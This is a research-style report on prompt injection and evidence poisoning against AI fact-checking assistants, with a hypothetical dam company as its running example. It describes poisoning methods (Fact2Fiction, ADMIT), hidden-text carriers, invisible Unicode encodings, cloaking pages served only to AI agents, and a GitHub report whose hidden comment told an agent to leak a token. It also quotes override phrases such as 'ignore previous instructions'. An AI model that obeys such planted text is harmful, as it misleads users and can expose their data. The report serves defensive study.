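The average hides what can happen to a single claim. Suppose the dam company puts its instruction in a post, and 500 people ask a bot whether that post is true. The bot has to read the post each time, so all 500 checks encounter the instruction. Suppose also that the model obeys 8% of the time, because the company has tried out different wordings on that particular bot:

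500 × 1 × 0.08 = 40

That makes 40 bad answers about one claim, twice as many as in the 100,000 checks, and all of them favour the company. Even at the original 1% rate, there would be five. Each answer may reach few people, though, because Grok's replies often have only small audiences, according to a study by Bobek and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite.

The 40 is also an average, and the number for any one post could be very different. He, Horne and Nevo found that their chatbots were highly consistent when different people asked about the same headline. If a bot is just as consistent about a post with an instruction in it, the instruction will tend to work on nearly everyone who asks or on nearly no one. In the extreme case, an 8% rate would mean that eight such posts in 100 misled all 500 people who asked and the other 92 misled nobody.

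## Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

The dam company could try to corrupt the verdict by publishing a false inspection result instead of an instruction. In tests on fact-checking systems, false evidence written to mislead them has generally reversed more verdicts than plain instructions have.

### Direct or indirect, instruction or data

Schlichtkrull classifies attacks on language models as direct or indirect, as with prompt injection. Attacks are also classified by whether the text is an instruction, which tells the model what to do, or data, which the model is meant to accept as true.

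| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A user orders a chatbot to drop its safety rules | A web page orders an assistant to answer "false" |
| Data | A user invents a sad story to persuade a chatbot to break a rule | A web page gives a false inspection result |

He calls indirect data attacks "attacks by content" and argues that researchers had neglected them. These attacks include planted falsehoods, which he illustrates by comparing two adverts for a £100 airline ticket. One adds an instruction to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, while the other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An AI agent shopping for a cheap ticket should disregard the instruction in the first advert. The refund in the second would be an excellent reason to buy if the seller paid it, but the agent can't tell from the wording whether the seller will.

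### Cases that are hard to sort

One way to tell a planted instruction from a planted falsehood is to ask whether the sentence could be true or false. Suppose a checker is reading a company's page about its dam. "Ignore other sources" can't be true or false, so it is an instruction, and the checker loses no evidence about the dam by disregarding it. If the page also gives the seepage through the dam as 2 litres a minute when the inspector measured 20, that sentence is data, and the checker has to compare it with the inspector's report.

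The sentence "The only official record is this page" is harder to classify. It is a statement, so it counts as data under Schlichtkrull's division, but a model that believes it will disregard the regulator's list, just as if it had obeyed an instruction to ignore other sources. A filter that deleted every sentence of this kind would also delete it from the regulator's own site, where it would be true and useful. The assistant therefore has to work out whose record is official, and Zhang and colleagues use the same question of authority to define an attack.

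Researchers don't always separate instructions from data in the same way. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier attack called CorruptRAG, which uses passages stating that many outdated documents wrongly support a claim and that the latest data refute it. They class these passages as malicious instructions. But apart from the word "note", their example contains only statements, so it would count as data under Schlichtkrull's division.

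A page can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the company accurately writes that the dam passed 41 of its 42 checks, but omits that the failed check, on the spillway gate, was enough to fail the whole inspection. A fact-checker could confirm every sentence and still reach the wrong verdict. Schlichtkrull counts omissions and biased presentation as attacks by content, and a checker can catch them only by finding the missing fact elsewhere.

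Some pages meant to mislead bots tell human readers the truth. Schlichtkrull describes fake eBay listings for scarce graphics cards that warned people not to buy. The sellers hoped to catch automated buyers that missed the warning, and he calls such listings "botbait".

### How often models passed false information on

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 fictional scenarios, ten in each of six areas. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios, and he edited them to make them more plausible. Each scenario gave the model a user's task and a single misleading text that it had supposedly found while researching. One text advertised an investment scheme with returns of 8% to 12% a month. The model was asked whether it should pass the information on to the user, and had to answer yes or no with a brief reason. A research agent makes the same kind of decision when it chooses what to put in a summary.

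With no protection, the models passed on an average of 88.6% of the texts, ranging from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for Command R+, Command A and the smallest Gemma 3 model. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed on 78.3% and the 405-billion-parameter version passed on 95.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

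The subject made a large difference:

| Area | Average of 19 models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 99.5% | 100% |
| Useless products | 98.2% | 90% |
| Law | 97.7% | 90% |
| Politics | 90.0% | 60% |
| Healthcare | 75.0% | 0% |
| Finance | 71.4% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare texts and accepted all ten charity appeals. A likely reason is that bogus cures and investments often have warning signs that a model can learn in training, such as implausibly high returns, while a fake charity's appeal can read exactly like a real charity's.

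Schlichtkrull also ran Grok 3 with the official prompt that xAI had published for the bot on X, which includes warnings not to trust sources blindly. The share of texts Grok passed on fell from 91.7% to 65.0%. When he removed the warnings, the share rose to only 70.0%, a difference of three scenarios, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the prompt.

These rates don't measure wrong verdicts, because the models saw one document at a time, with no rival source to compare it with, and never judged a claim. A model might also include a doubtful document in a summary to warn the user about it. Schlichtkrull reports no results for honest documents, so a model that passes on everything it finds would look the same as one that accepted every scam as true. He also didn't test the same scenarios with instructions in place of false information, so the experiment doesn't show which works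 better.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have superseded them. The rates also fell sharply when he supplied a fact-check or a warning about the source. A later section covers this defence.

### Poisoning a fact-checker's evidence

Other researchers have attacked complete fact-checking systems by adding false documents to the evidence the systems search, which is known as poisoning. *Fact-Saboteurs*, published by Abdelnabi and Fritz in 2023, classifies ways to manipulate a fact-checker's evidence. According to Wu and colleagues, it treated a change from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" as a successful "camouflage" attack. Two newer attacks, Fact2Fiction and ADMIT, aim to reverse the verdict completely.

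Fact2Fiction (He et al.) targets systems such as InFact and DEFAME, whose narrower searches often find genuine evidence against a single false story. It therefore also plants false answers to the sub-questions these systems are likely to search.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the system works internally, but must be able to ask it about the claim beforehand and add documents to the evidence it searches. The attack begins by collecting the system's original verdict and the reasons for it. A language model then splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions and invents a false answer to each, so that the answers agree with one another and contradict the system's reasons.

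For example, one system correctly rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, because the bill let people grow food for themselves and trade it. A crude attack would just assert that the bill restricts gardening. Fact2Fiction instead countered the system's reason by claiming that the bill imposed strict registration requirements on sharing and trading food, and so severely limited gardening for personal use.

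The model also scores each sub-question from 0 to 10 by its importance to the system's original reasoning. If the attacker can plant *m* documents, sub-question *k* gets roughly

*m* × *w*ₖ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₗ)

of them, where *w*ₖ is its score and *l* is the number of sub-questions. Each document is a passage of at most 30 words with a likely search query placed in front of it, which helps the system's search to find it.

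He and colleagues tested the attack on AVeriTeC claims that each system had already judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim came with an average of 823 genuine documents, so adding 1% meant planting about eight passages and adding 8% meant planting about 66. The table gives the share of verdicts that each attack reversed.

| Planted text | DEFAME, 1% added | DEFAME, 8% added | InFact, 1% added | InFact, 8% added |
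|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to output a verdict | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| Bare assertion of the false conclusion | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |

The instruction worked about as well as just stating that a false claim was true or a true one false, so the command itself seems to have added very little.

DEFAME usually retrieved the planted instruction and still didn't return the requested verdict. The instructions quoted the claim, and when they made up 1% of the collection, they made up 42.9% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. Their weak results against DEFAME therefore can't be mainly due to semantic search rarely retrieving them, as He and colleagues had argued it would.

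The percentages of planted text also understate the attack. At 1%, Fact2Fiction's false passages made up 64.8% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. InFact's result is more worrying, because nearly half its verdicts flipped even though only 25.4% of its retrieved evidence was false.

The attack is stronger because fact-checkers publish reasons with their verdicts. These reasons help readers, but they also show an attacker which evidence to contradict. When He and colleagues ignored the reasons and spread the planted passages evenly over the sub-questions, the attack's success rate against InFact at 1% fell from 46.0% to 33.6%.

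Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When DEFAME used Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead, the attack succeeded only about 25% of the time at 1%, though still about 46% of the time at 8%. The attacker also placed documents directly into a stored collection. On the open web, the dam company would have to get eight pages into the search results for a single claim.

ADMIT needs fewer documents. Wu and colleagues call it an indirect prompt injection, but their rules bar the attacker from using malicious instructions or unreadable text. Its passages are fake news, such as an invented Reuters report that a film studio had digitally placed Leonardo DiCaprio's face on another actor. In this report's terms, ADMIT plants falsehoods, so its success rates don't measure how often models follow planted instructions.

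The attacker can add a few passages but has no access to the target's search tool or language model, so ADMIT first tests its passages on a stand-in fact-checker. It searches the web for the genuine evidence that the target is likely to find, then has a language model write a false passage of up to 50 words. The stand-in reads the false passage alongside the genuine evidence. If the stand-in still gives the right verdict, the model rewrites the passage and tries again, up to 50 times. In a sample of 100 claims, 41% needed only one attempt, and successful passages cost an average of $0.013 each.

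Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 86% after planting five passages in a collection of 5.4 million, less than one millionth of the total. But in many of the tests the fact-checker read only five passages, and the search found almost every planted one, so the false text could have filled the whole context.

The tests in which the fact-checker read ten passages are more informative, because at least five of those passages had to be genuine. The table gives the range of GPT-4o's results across four sets of claims (general, health, science and climate).

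| Planted text | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6–18% | 5–11% |
| CorruptRAG ("the latest data refute this") | 16–50% | 31–58% |
| ADMIT | 21–48% | 59–82% |

CorruptRAG did slightly better than ADMIT on three of the four sets when only one passage was planted, even though it offers no real evidence and needs no testing beforehand. It just tells the model which sources are out of date. A page that claims to be the only official record makes the same kind of appeal, so the hard cases are among the most effective.

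Plain instructions worked better against Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. A single instruction reversed 31% to 50% of the model's verdicts, compared with 43% to 58% for a single ADMIT passage. On the general claims, repeating the instruction reduced its success rate from 39% with one copy to 14% with five.

The fact-checkers received only the text of all these passages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may also consider who published a document and when. The dam company's name on a page should affect how much a system trusts that page.

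### When a model's own knowledge helps

The facts a model learns in training sometimes protect it from planted falsehoods. Wu and colleagues sorted general claims by how the model judged them from memory and with genuine evidence. ADMIT succeeded on 52% of claims that the model judged correctly both ways, 75% of those where memory and evidence disagreed, and 98% of those where the model found too little information either way and the official label was also "not enough information".

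The quality of the false evidence also matters. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news stories into 4,800 false claims and invent evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, a second flagged anything that conflicted with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove the conflicts. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

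The models mostly rated the claims as not credible when shown no evidence. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94. Crude first drafts of the fabricated evidence lowered it to 1.72, but after three rounds of rewriting, the rating rose to 3.91. On average, the refined evidence raised the models' ratings by 93.0%, and a single refined item raised GPT-5's by 85.4%.

Reasoning at length before answering didn't help. Qwen-turbo rated the subtlest claims 4.05 with its reasoning mode on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models put too much weight on whether the evidence is coherent and too little on whether it is true.

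However, the models could not look for opposing evidence, so some increase in belief was reasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the finished evidence credible, and a person who read several credible reports of an event and nothing against it would also tend to believe it. The experiment therefore shows that a model's memory alone is a weak defence against well-made evidence. It does not show how the same model would do with a search engine.

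*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models kept a correct verdict after seeing false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by altering genuine evidence. The researchers first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as sure of its verdict if it answered the same way every time.

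Resisting false evidence is useful only if the model still accepts true evidence. The study therefore also calculates a margin:

margin = *C* − (1 − *P*)

Here *C* is the share of wrong verdicts the model corrects when given true evidence, and *P* is the share of correct verdicts it keeps when given false evidence. A positive margin means true evidence is more likely to correct the model than false evidence is to mislead it.

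| Model | Correct verdicts kept when sure | Correct verdicts kept when unsure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 44.1% | +0.235 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 55.8% | −0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 48.5% | +0.085 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 60.8% | −0.115 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 48.8% | −0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 25.3% | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 33.0% | −0.661 |

Five of the seven models resisted false evidence better when they were sure of their verdicts, although for Phi-4 the difference was tiny. Mistral-7B's 71.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was both sure and correct on only about 5% of claims. Knowing more didn't guarantee resistance either. Qwen3-32B got 87.7% of the claims right from memory, the most of any model, but kept only about half of those verdicts after reading false evidence.

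Only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had positive margins. Developers can't fix this just by making models less responsive to evidence, because true evidence already corrected the models' confident wrong answers only 25% to 44% of the time.

In the Northmere case, what the model learned in training would hardly help, because the inspection took place after training ended. The claim would resemble the group of claims on which ADMIT succeeded 98% of the time, at least until the assistant found the regulator's list.

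### Whether attackers still need instructions

The poisoning experiments support Schlichtkrull's argument that an attacker can manipulate an AI agent without injecting instructions, but they don't show that instructions are obsolete. Both studies compared a carefully tailored falsehood with a plain, fixed command, and an attacker who kept rewording the command might do better. Chang and colleagues also found that many openly available models gave an injected fixed answer nearly every time, though these models were answering questions rather than checking claims.

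An attacker can reuse the same instruction against many claims. The dam company could write one sentence telling AI systems to reject any criticism of its dams, and that sentence would apply to claims about inspections, leaks or unpaid fines, including claims that nobody had made yet. The company would need no facts or knowledge of the other evidence to write it. A planted falsehood has to fit one claim and sound plausible beside whatever else the assistant finds. Language models have made such text cheap to write, at about a cent per passage in ADMIT, but the attacker still has to produce and publish a new passage for every claim.

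The company can also hide an instruction from residents. It could hide a false inspection result the same way, but if it wants to deceive residents too, it has to publish the result where they can see it, and the inspector or a journalist may then read it.

A planted falsehood is much harder for software to spot than a planted instruction. A filter that searches for commands can catch a sentence addressed to AI systems, which looks out of place on a page about a dam, but it would find nothing unusual in a sentence stating that the dam passed. Even a classifier trained to detect fake news labeled nearly all of ADMIT's passages as real. To catch the false result, an assistant has to check it against the regulator's list.

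The company could also put the hidden instruction and the false inspection result on the same page. A filter might remove the instruction but leave the false result. The assistant would also lose the clearest sign that the page was untrustworthy, unless the filter reported what it had removed.

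## Text that the model reads and people do not see

The dam company can hide an instruction from residents because a browser and an AI assistant process the same web page differently. When someone opens the press page, the company's server sends a file of HTML, the code used to write web pages. The file contains the page's words, tags that mark headings, links and images, and style rules that set colours, sizes and positions.

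If a web page's style rules set a paragraph to "display: none", a browser draws the page without that paragraph, although its words are still in the file. Many assistants instead use a text extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards the tags and style rules. The extractor copies the undisplayed paragraph too, and nothing in its output marks it as hidden.

### What reaches the model

An assistant can also receive a page in other forms. Khodayari and Acharya tested four: extracted plain text, the HTML, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The full response includes headers, short technical fields that the server sends before the page. A structured snapshot is an outline of the page's headings, links and other elements, much like the one a browser gives to a screen reader for blind users. Other assistants look at a screenshot,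 which contains only pixels.

The table shows which carriers usually reach the model in each form, though products differ in the details.

| Carrier | Extracted text | Raw code | Structured snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element styled as hidden | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White or tiny text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comment in the code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alt text of an image | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
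| Page description in the metadata | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Structured data | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
| Response header | No | Only in the full response | No | No |

Alt text describes an image for people who can't see it. A simple extractor drops it, but a program that converts pages to Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation, often keeps it. A page's metadata may include a short description for search engines to display, and its structured data gives them labelled facts such as the author and date. Khodayari and Acharya found planted instructions in all seven of these carriers.

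Extraction also removes evidence that somebody hid the text. A model reading the HTML can see "display: none" beside the dam company's sentence, but in extracted text the sentence appears among ordinary paragraphs. Khodayari and Acharya give this as the likely reason that models obeyed planted instructions most often in plain text. However, in their tests, 20.3% of the HTML trials ended in an error, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text trials, because many pages were too long for the model's context when given as HTML. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep using extracted text.

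A screenshot leaves out most hidden text, but the line between hidden and visible isn't sharp. Khodayari and Acharya counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Most people can read medium grey text on white, which falls just short of that. Some of the text Khodayari and Acharya counted as hidden may therefore have been only faint, and a model could read it in a screenshot.

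The same gap exists on sites where users write the text. GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, never displays comments in a post's code, but most AI agents that work there receive them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a July 2026 bug report for Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant. The maintainers saw an ordinary complaint about a crash at startup. The report's code also contained a comment addressed to the AI agent that checks for duplicate reports, with instructions to copy a secret access token to a place from which it could leak.

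### A page with six instructions

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tracked six planted instructions from a web page to an AI assistant. He published a fake council page about bin collections, with a subscription price of £52 a year, then asked the AI system he runs at home about the bins.

He put one instruction in each of six places: a comment in the code, a block set to "display: none", white text on a white background, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element that screen readers would skip, and a visible note to AI assistants. One instruction was for the assistant to say that the subscription was free. The other five were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, and start another agent.

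The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text. It passed on the other four instructions as ordinary page text, including the one about the free subscription. A person looking at the page could see only one of those four.

Saxton asked his question from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the AI gave the correct prices and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and followed none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

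This was one person's test of one fairly easy page. Five of the instructions had nothing to do with bins. The sixth contradicted a price on the same page, so the assistant could see the right answer there. The dam company's sentence would be harder to dismiss, because it concerns the question the resident asked and the evidence against it is on other sites. Saxton doesn't rely on the model's refusal, since the next page will use different wording.

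### Characters with no visible shape

People who write social media posts normally can't add style rules or code comments, but they can paste in any characters the platform accepts, and some characters are invisible.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirrors the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Each tag character's number is the ordinary character's number plus a fixed amount, E0000 in hexadecimal (base 16):

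tag character = ordinary character + E0000

The letter R is number 52 in hexadecimal, so its invisible counterpart is E0052. A program can turn a string of tag characters back into English by subtracting E0000 from each character's number, but most software doesn't display them.

Another method uses two zero-width characters, one for 0 and the other for 1. Computers can store each basic English character as eight binary digits, so a message of *n* characters becomes 8*n* invisible ones. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gives the example of a 12-character message that takes 96 invisible characters.

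Invisible characters survive copying because they are part of the text. White text usually becomes visible when pasted into a plain text box, because the page sets its colour. Tag characters stay blank wherever the software has no shape to draw for them. A resident who copied a sentence from the dam company's page into a chat window could paste a hidden instruction without noticing, and the model would receive it as part of the user's message. Pasting the sentence into a post could carry the instruction there too, unless the platform removes such characters.

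Whether a character is invisible depends on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but warns that some could be visible in other browsers or editors.

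A model can receive invisible characters without decoding the text they spell. Graves tested this on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. He gave them 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the models gave only that answer.

The models obeyed the hidden message in at most 1.1% of trials when they had no tools and no hint that the text contained one. When they could run Python code but still had no hint, they obeyed in 0% to 11% of trials. The rate reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases, but only when the model had both the tool and information about the encoding. The models also differed in which encodings they could decode. With both forms of help, Claude Opus 4 always followed messages written in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 almost never followed those but obeyed about 70% of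 messages written in zero-width characters.

Graves put the hints in the system prompt, which contains the developer's rules for the model and which the dam company can't edit. The company could explain the encoding in visible text on its page, but residents would see it, and models are supposed to give less weight to a web page than to a developer's rules. Invisible characters therefore look like a poor way to instruct a checker that hasn't been told to look for them, though the evidence comes from only five models, which newer ones have since surpassed.

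Deleting all zero-width and tag characters would damage legitimate text. Some Indian scripts need zero-width characters to join letters correctly, many emoji use them to combine several symbols, and the flag emoji of some regions use tag characters.

### Search snippets that don't match the page

A planted message can be in a search result instead of on the page itself. An assistant often reads the result before it opens any page. The result may contain the page's address, its title, a short summary called a snippet, and sometimes the page's text. Search engines can take the snippet from the description that the site's owner writes in the page's metadata.

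Suppose the dam company writes in a web page's metadata that the Northmere dam has passed its inspection, and fills the page itself with neutral paragraphs about the dam's history. Residents who open the page will find nothing false on it, but an assistant that treats the snippet as evidence may answer "refuted".

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested this mismatch on 13 models with 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The snippet promoted a product or service, while the page text was neutral. The models recommended the attacker's choice in seven of 572 answers (1.2%), and no model did so more than twice.

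The same researchers also hid text in carriers such as code comments and undisplayed elements. Hidden commands worked in 0.3% of cases and hidden false facts in 2.4%. Both used the same carriers, so the difference came from the wording. False facts also did better than commands in the earlier tests with poisoned evidence. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the successes with hidden false facts.

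The low rate for snippets comes from tests in which the model also had the page's text and could have noticed the mismatch. Paywalls and blocks on automated readers often keep the model from getting that text. About 30% of the genuine search results in the study came with only a snippet. A company could put a false claim in its metadata and then block AI crawlers from the page, so that the assistant sees only the snippet. The study didn't test that combination, and search engines sometimes write their own snippets instead of using the owner's description.

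### Different pages for people and AI systems

The dam company could also send AI systems a different page from the one people see. A request for a web page normally includes a user agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting software. A server can read that line and send one page to Chrome and another to ChatGPT. This practice is called cloaking, and it has long been used to deceive search engines.

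A suspicious resident could find an instruction in hidden text by opening the page's code. Cloaking prevents this, because a resident who followed the assistant's link would receive the harmless page, and its code would contain no trace of the version served to the assistant.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, lists several ways for a server to recognise an AI agent. Besides reading the user-agent string, it can check whether the request comes from a data centre, whether the visitor runs the page's scripts, whether the browser has settings typical of automation software, and whether the mouse moves like a person's. He built a test site that showed people technical documentation but told agents to prove their identity with a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked on Cursor, an AI code editor, with all three models he tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though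 he doesn't report how many times he ran it.

A cloaked page can mislead an AI system without containing instructions. SPLX, an AI security company, created a website for an invented designer called Zerphina Quortane. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that people saw a normal portfolio, while AI systems received a profile accusing her of sabotaging products. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, repeated the accusations. Because Quortane doesn't exist, Atlas would have found little elsewhere to contradict them.

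In a second test, SPLX gave Atlas five fictional job candidates to score out of 100. One candidate's page sent AI systems a CV with grander titles and achievements than the one people saw. She came first with 88 points, but last with 26 when SPLX gave the model the CV that people saw. The other four candidates got the same scores both times, so the different CV is the likely cause. However, SPLX also changed how it supplied the pages, using the live web the first time and downloaded files the second time, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

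User-agent cloaking is easiest against AI systems that identify themselves. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* found that ChatGPT's page fetcher identified itself and stopped when a site disallowed it, while Perplexity also fetched pages under a user agent that didn't identify it. But a determined site may still detect an AI system that hides its user agent. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, still recognised all the undeclared traffic it observed as coming from a bot.

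Site owners also cloak for reasons other than deception. *Quick Tip*, by the marketing agency iPullRank, proposes that sites load some of their content with a script and block AI crawlers from it, so that chatbots can't copy the site's best material. If the local newspaper did this with the paragraph that reports the failed inspection, a fact-checking assistant could read the article and find no support for the claim.

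Nobody knows how much cloaking is aimed at AI systems. Khodayari and Acharya searched pages collected by an ordinary web crawler, and they point out that a server could have sent that crawler a version without hidden instructions.

### Hidden text that isn't an attack

Some hidden text is there for good reasons, so a checker can't treat all of it as hostile. Alt text and screen-reader labels make pages usable for blind people, and menus and "read more" sections often stay hidden until someone clicks on them. The Northmere newspaper might illustrate its article with a photograph of the inspection notice and give the notice's wording only in the alt text. An assistant that can't see images would need that text to use the photograph as evidence.

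Nakibly and Babo measured how often hidden text on GitHub is an attack. They scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, and found hidden text in about 4.9 million, or 3.4%. Only 2,281 of these contained hidden text addressed to AI systems, and 43 were attacks, or roughly one for every 114,000 items with hidden text.

About two-thirds of the AI-directed text came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example with a marker showing that one agent had already taken on a task. Other hidden notes contained requests for contributors' agents to identify themselves, or instructions for AI reviewers on what tone to use.

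The wording of a hidden instruction was a poor guide to its purpose. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found 11 more attacks among items the classifier had put in a different category. The reviewers had to consider who wrote the text and whose agent would read it, because an instruction to skip a report is an ordinary order when a project gives it to its own agent but may be an attack when it comes from a stranger.

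GitHub differs from the pages a fact-checker typically reads. Programmers routinely leave notes in code comments, and Nakibly and Babo excluded declared security tests. A hidden sentence on a page about a disputed claim is probably more suspicious than one in a bug report, but it doesn't prove bad intent.

Some site owners address AI readers openly. While assessing sources for his own search system, Saxton found that a software company had instructed any AI reading its documentation to fetch an index file first. Google's researchers found joking and well-meant instructions on ordinary websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One site owner told AI agents to "tweet like a bird", and others asked them to remind users to check the facts for themselves.

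Attackers can use visible text too. One of the four instructions that reached Saxton's assistant was visible, as is almost anything a user writes in a reply. The dam company could print its instruction in small but readable type at the bottom of the press page, where few residents would look. A filter that removed only hidden text would leave it in place.

A test with a school algebra quiz shows why hidden text can be hard to judge even when an assistant notices it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, made two identical-looking PDFs of the quiz, each with five problems and an optional challenge. A PDF can contain a layer of text that software reads separately from the printed page. In one file, this layer also contained a sixth problem, a request for the AI to name its maker and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining*.

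Howard gave the files to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete set of worked answers. With the altered file, neither assistant named its maker, provided a signature or repeated the phrase. Both solved the sixth problem, although Codex wrote that it was treating notes to AI systems as content and not as instructions. Claude explained that the problem wasn't on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness.

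Howard ran each assistant only once on each file, so the test gives no failure rate. The assistants may not have done anything wrong, since a teacher might want to know about a sixth problem, and both answer sheets mentioned that it was hidden. But the problem got through because it looked like part of the assignment, while the odder requests did not. Text hidden in a PDF of the Northmere inspection report could similarly be written as one more finding in the inspector's style. A long answer might mention that the finding doesn't appear on the printed page, but a two-sentence reply in a thread would probably leave that out.

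## How common planted instructions are and how often models obey them

The earlier estimate of corrupted verdicts used illustrative figures for exposure (how often a planted instruction reaches the model) and the compliance rate (how often the model obeys it). Researchers have since measured compliance rates and counted the pages that contain planted instructions (prevalence). A high figure for one of these doesn't imply a high figure for the others. For example, an instruction might appear on thousands of pages that no assistant opens.

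### How many pages contain planted instructions

The largest count comes from Khodayari and Acharya, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and security reports, then swapped in synonyms to bring the total to 3,963. Their software found 27,860 matches in 1.2 billion URLs.

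Many of these matches were harmless, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as a page that attempts it. Two reviewers sorted the matches, some in groups and some one by one, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The researchers found the rest of their 15,387 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers and devices connected to the internet. These brought the total to 11,722 pages. The researchers retrieved only matching pages from both services, so these results shouldn't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are.

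The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the Common Crawl sample. Just 54 templates covered 95% of the instructions, and the most common, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. The number of people planting instructions is therefore probably much smaller than the number of affected pages.

The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained a planted instruction.

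Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instructions, as the dam company did on its press page. Another 17.6% were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 instructions, were in users' comments and posts.

These figures are a lower bound, as Khodayari and Acharya acknowledge. Their search could miss instructions in unusual wording or other languages, and it didn't cover text inside images. It might also miss the dam company's sentence, since a request that AI systems report a claim as false needn't include any of the stock phrases. The list of phrases also shaped the finding that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's current task, since a search for phrases about ignoring earlier instructions will mostly find instructions of that kind.

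Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner.

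Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise could be a few dozen cases or several thousand. Each monthly edition contains between 2 and 3 billion pages, and a larger one would contain more cases even if prevalence stayed the same.

The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

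These findings provide little information about social media. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or bar crawlers, which excludes most of X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Google wrote that people had observed prompt injections on social media, but left them for a separate study. The 1.8% from users' comments and posts therefore comes mostly from blogs and forums, and doesn't measure the rate in threads where people summon Grok.

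### What the instructions ask for

Most of the instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found would not produce a false verdict even if a model obeyed them. The table groups the instructions by aim. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
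| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in a form |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Do some unrelated task |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's rules |

A resident who asked about the dam and got a list of random numbers would know something had gone wrong. The attempts to manipulate a reputation, about 10% of the total, are more relevant to fact-checking because the result could pass for an ordinary answer.

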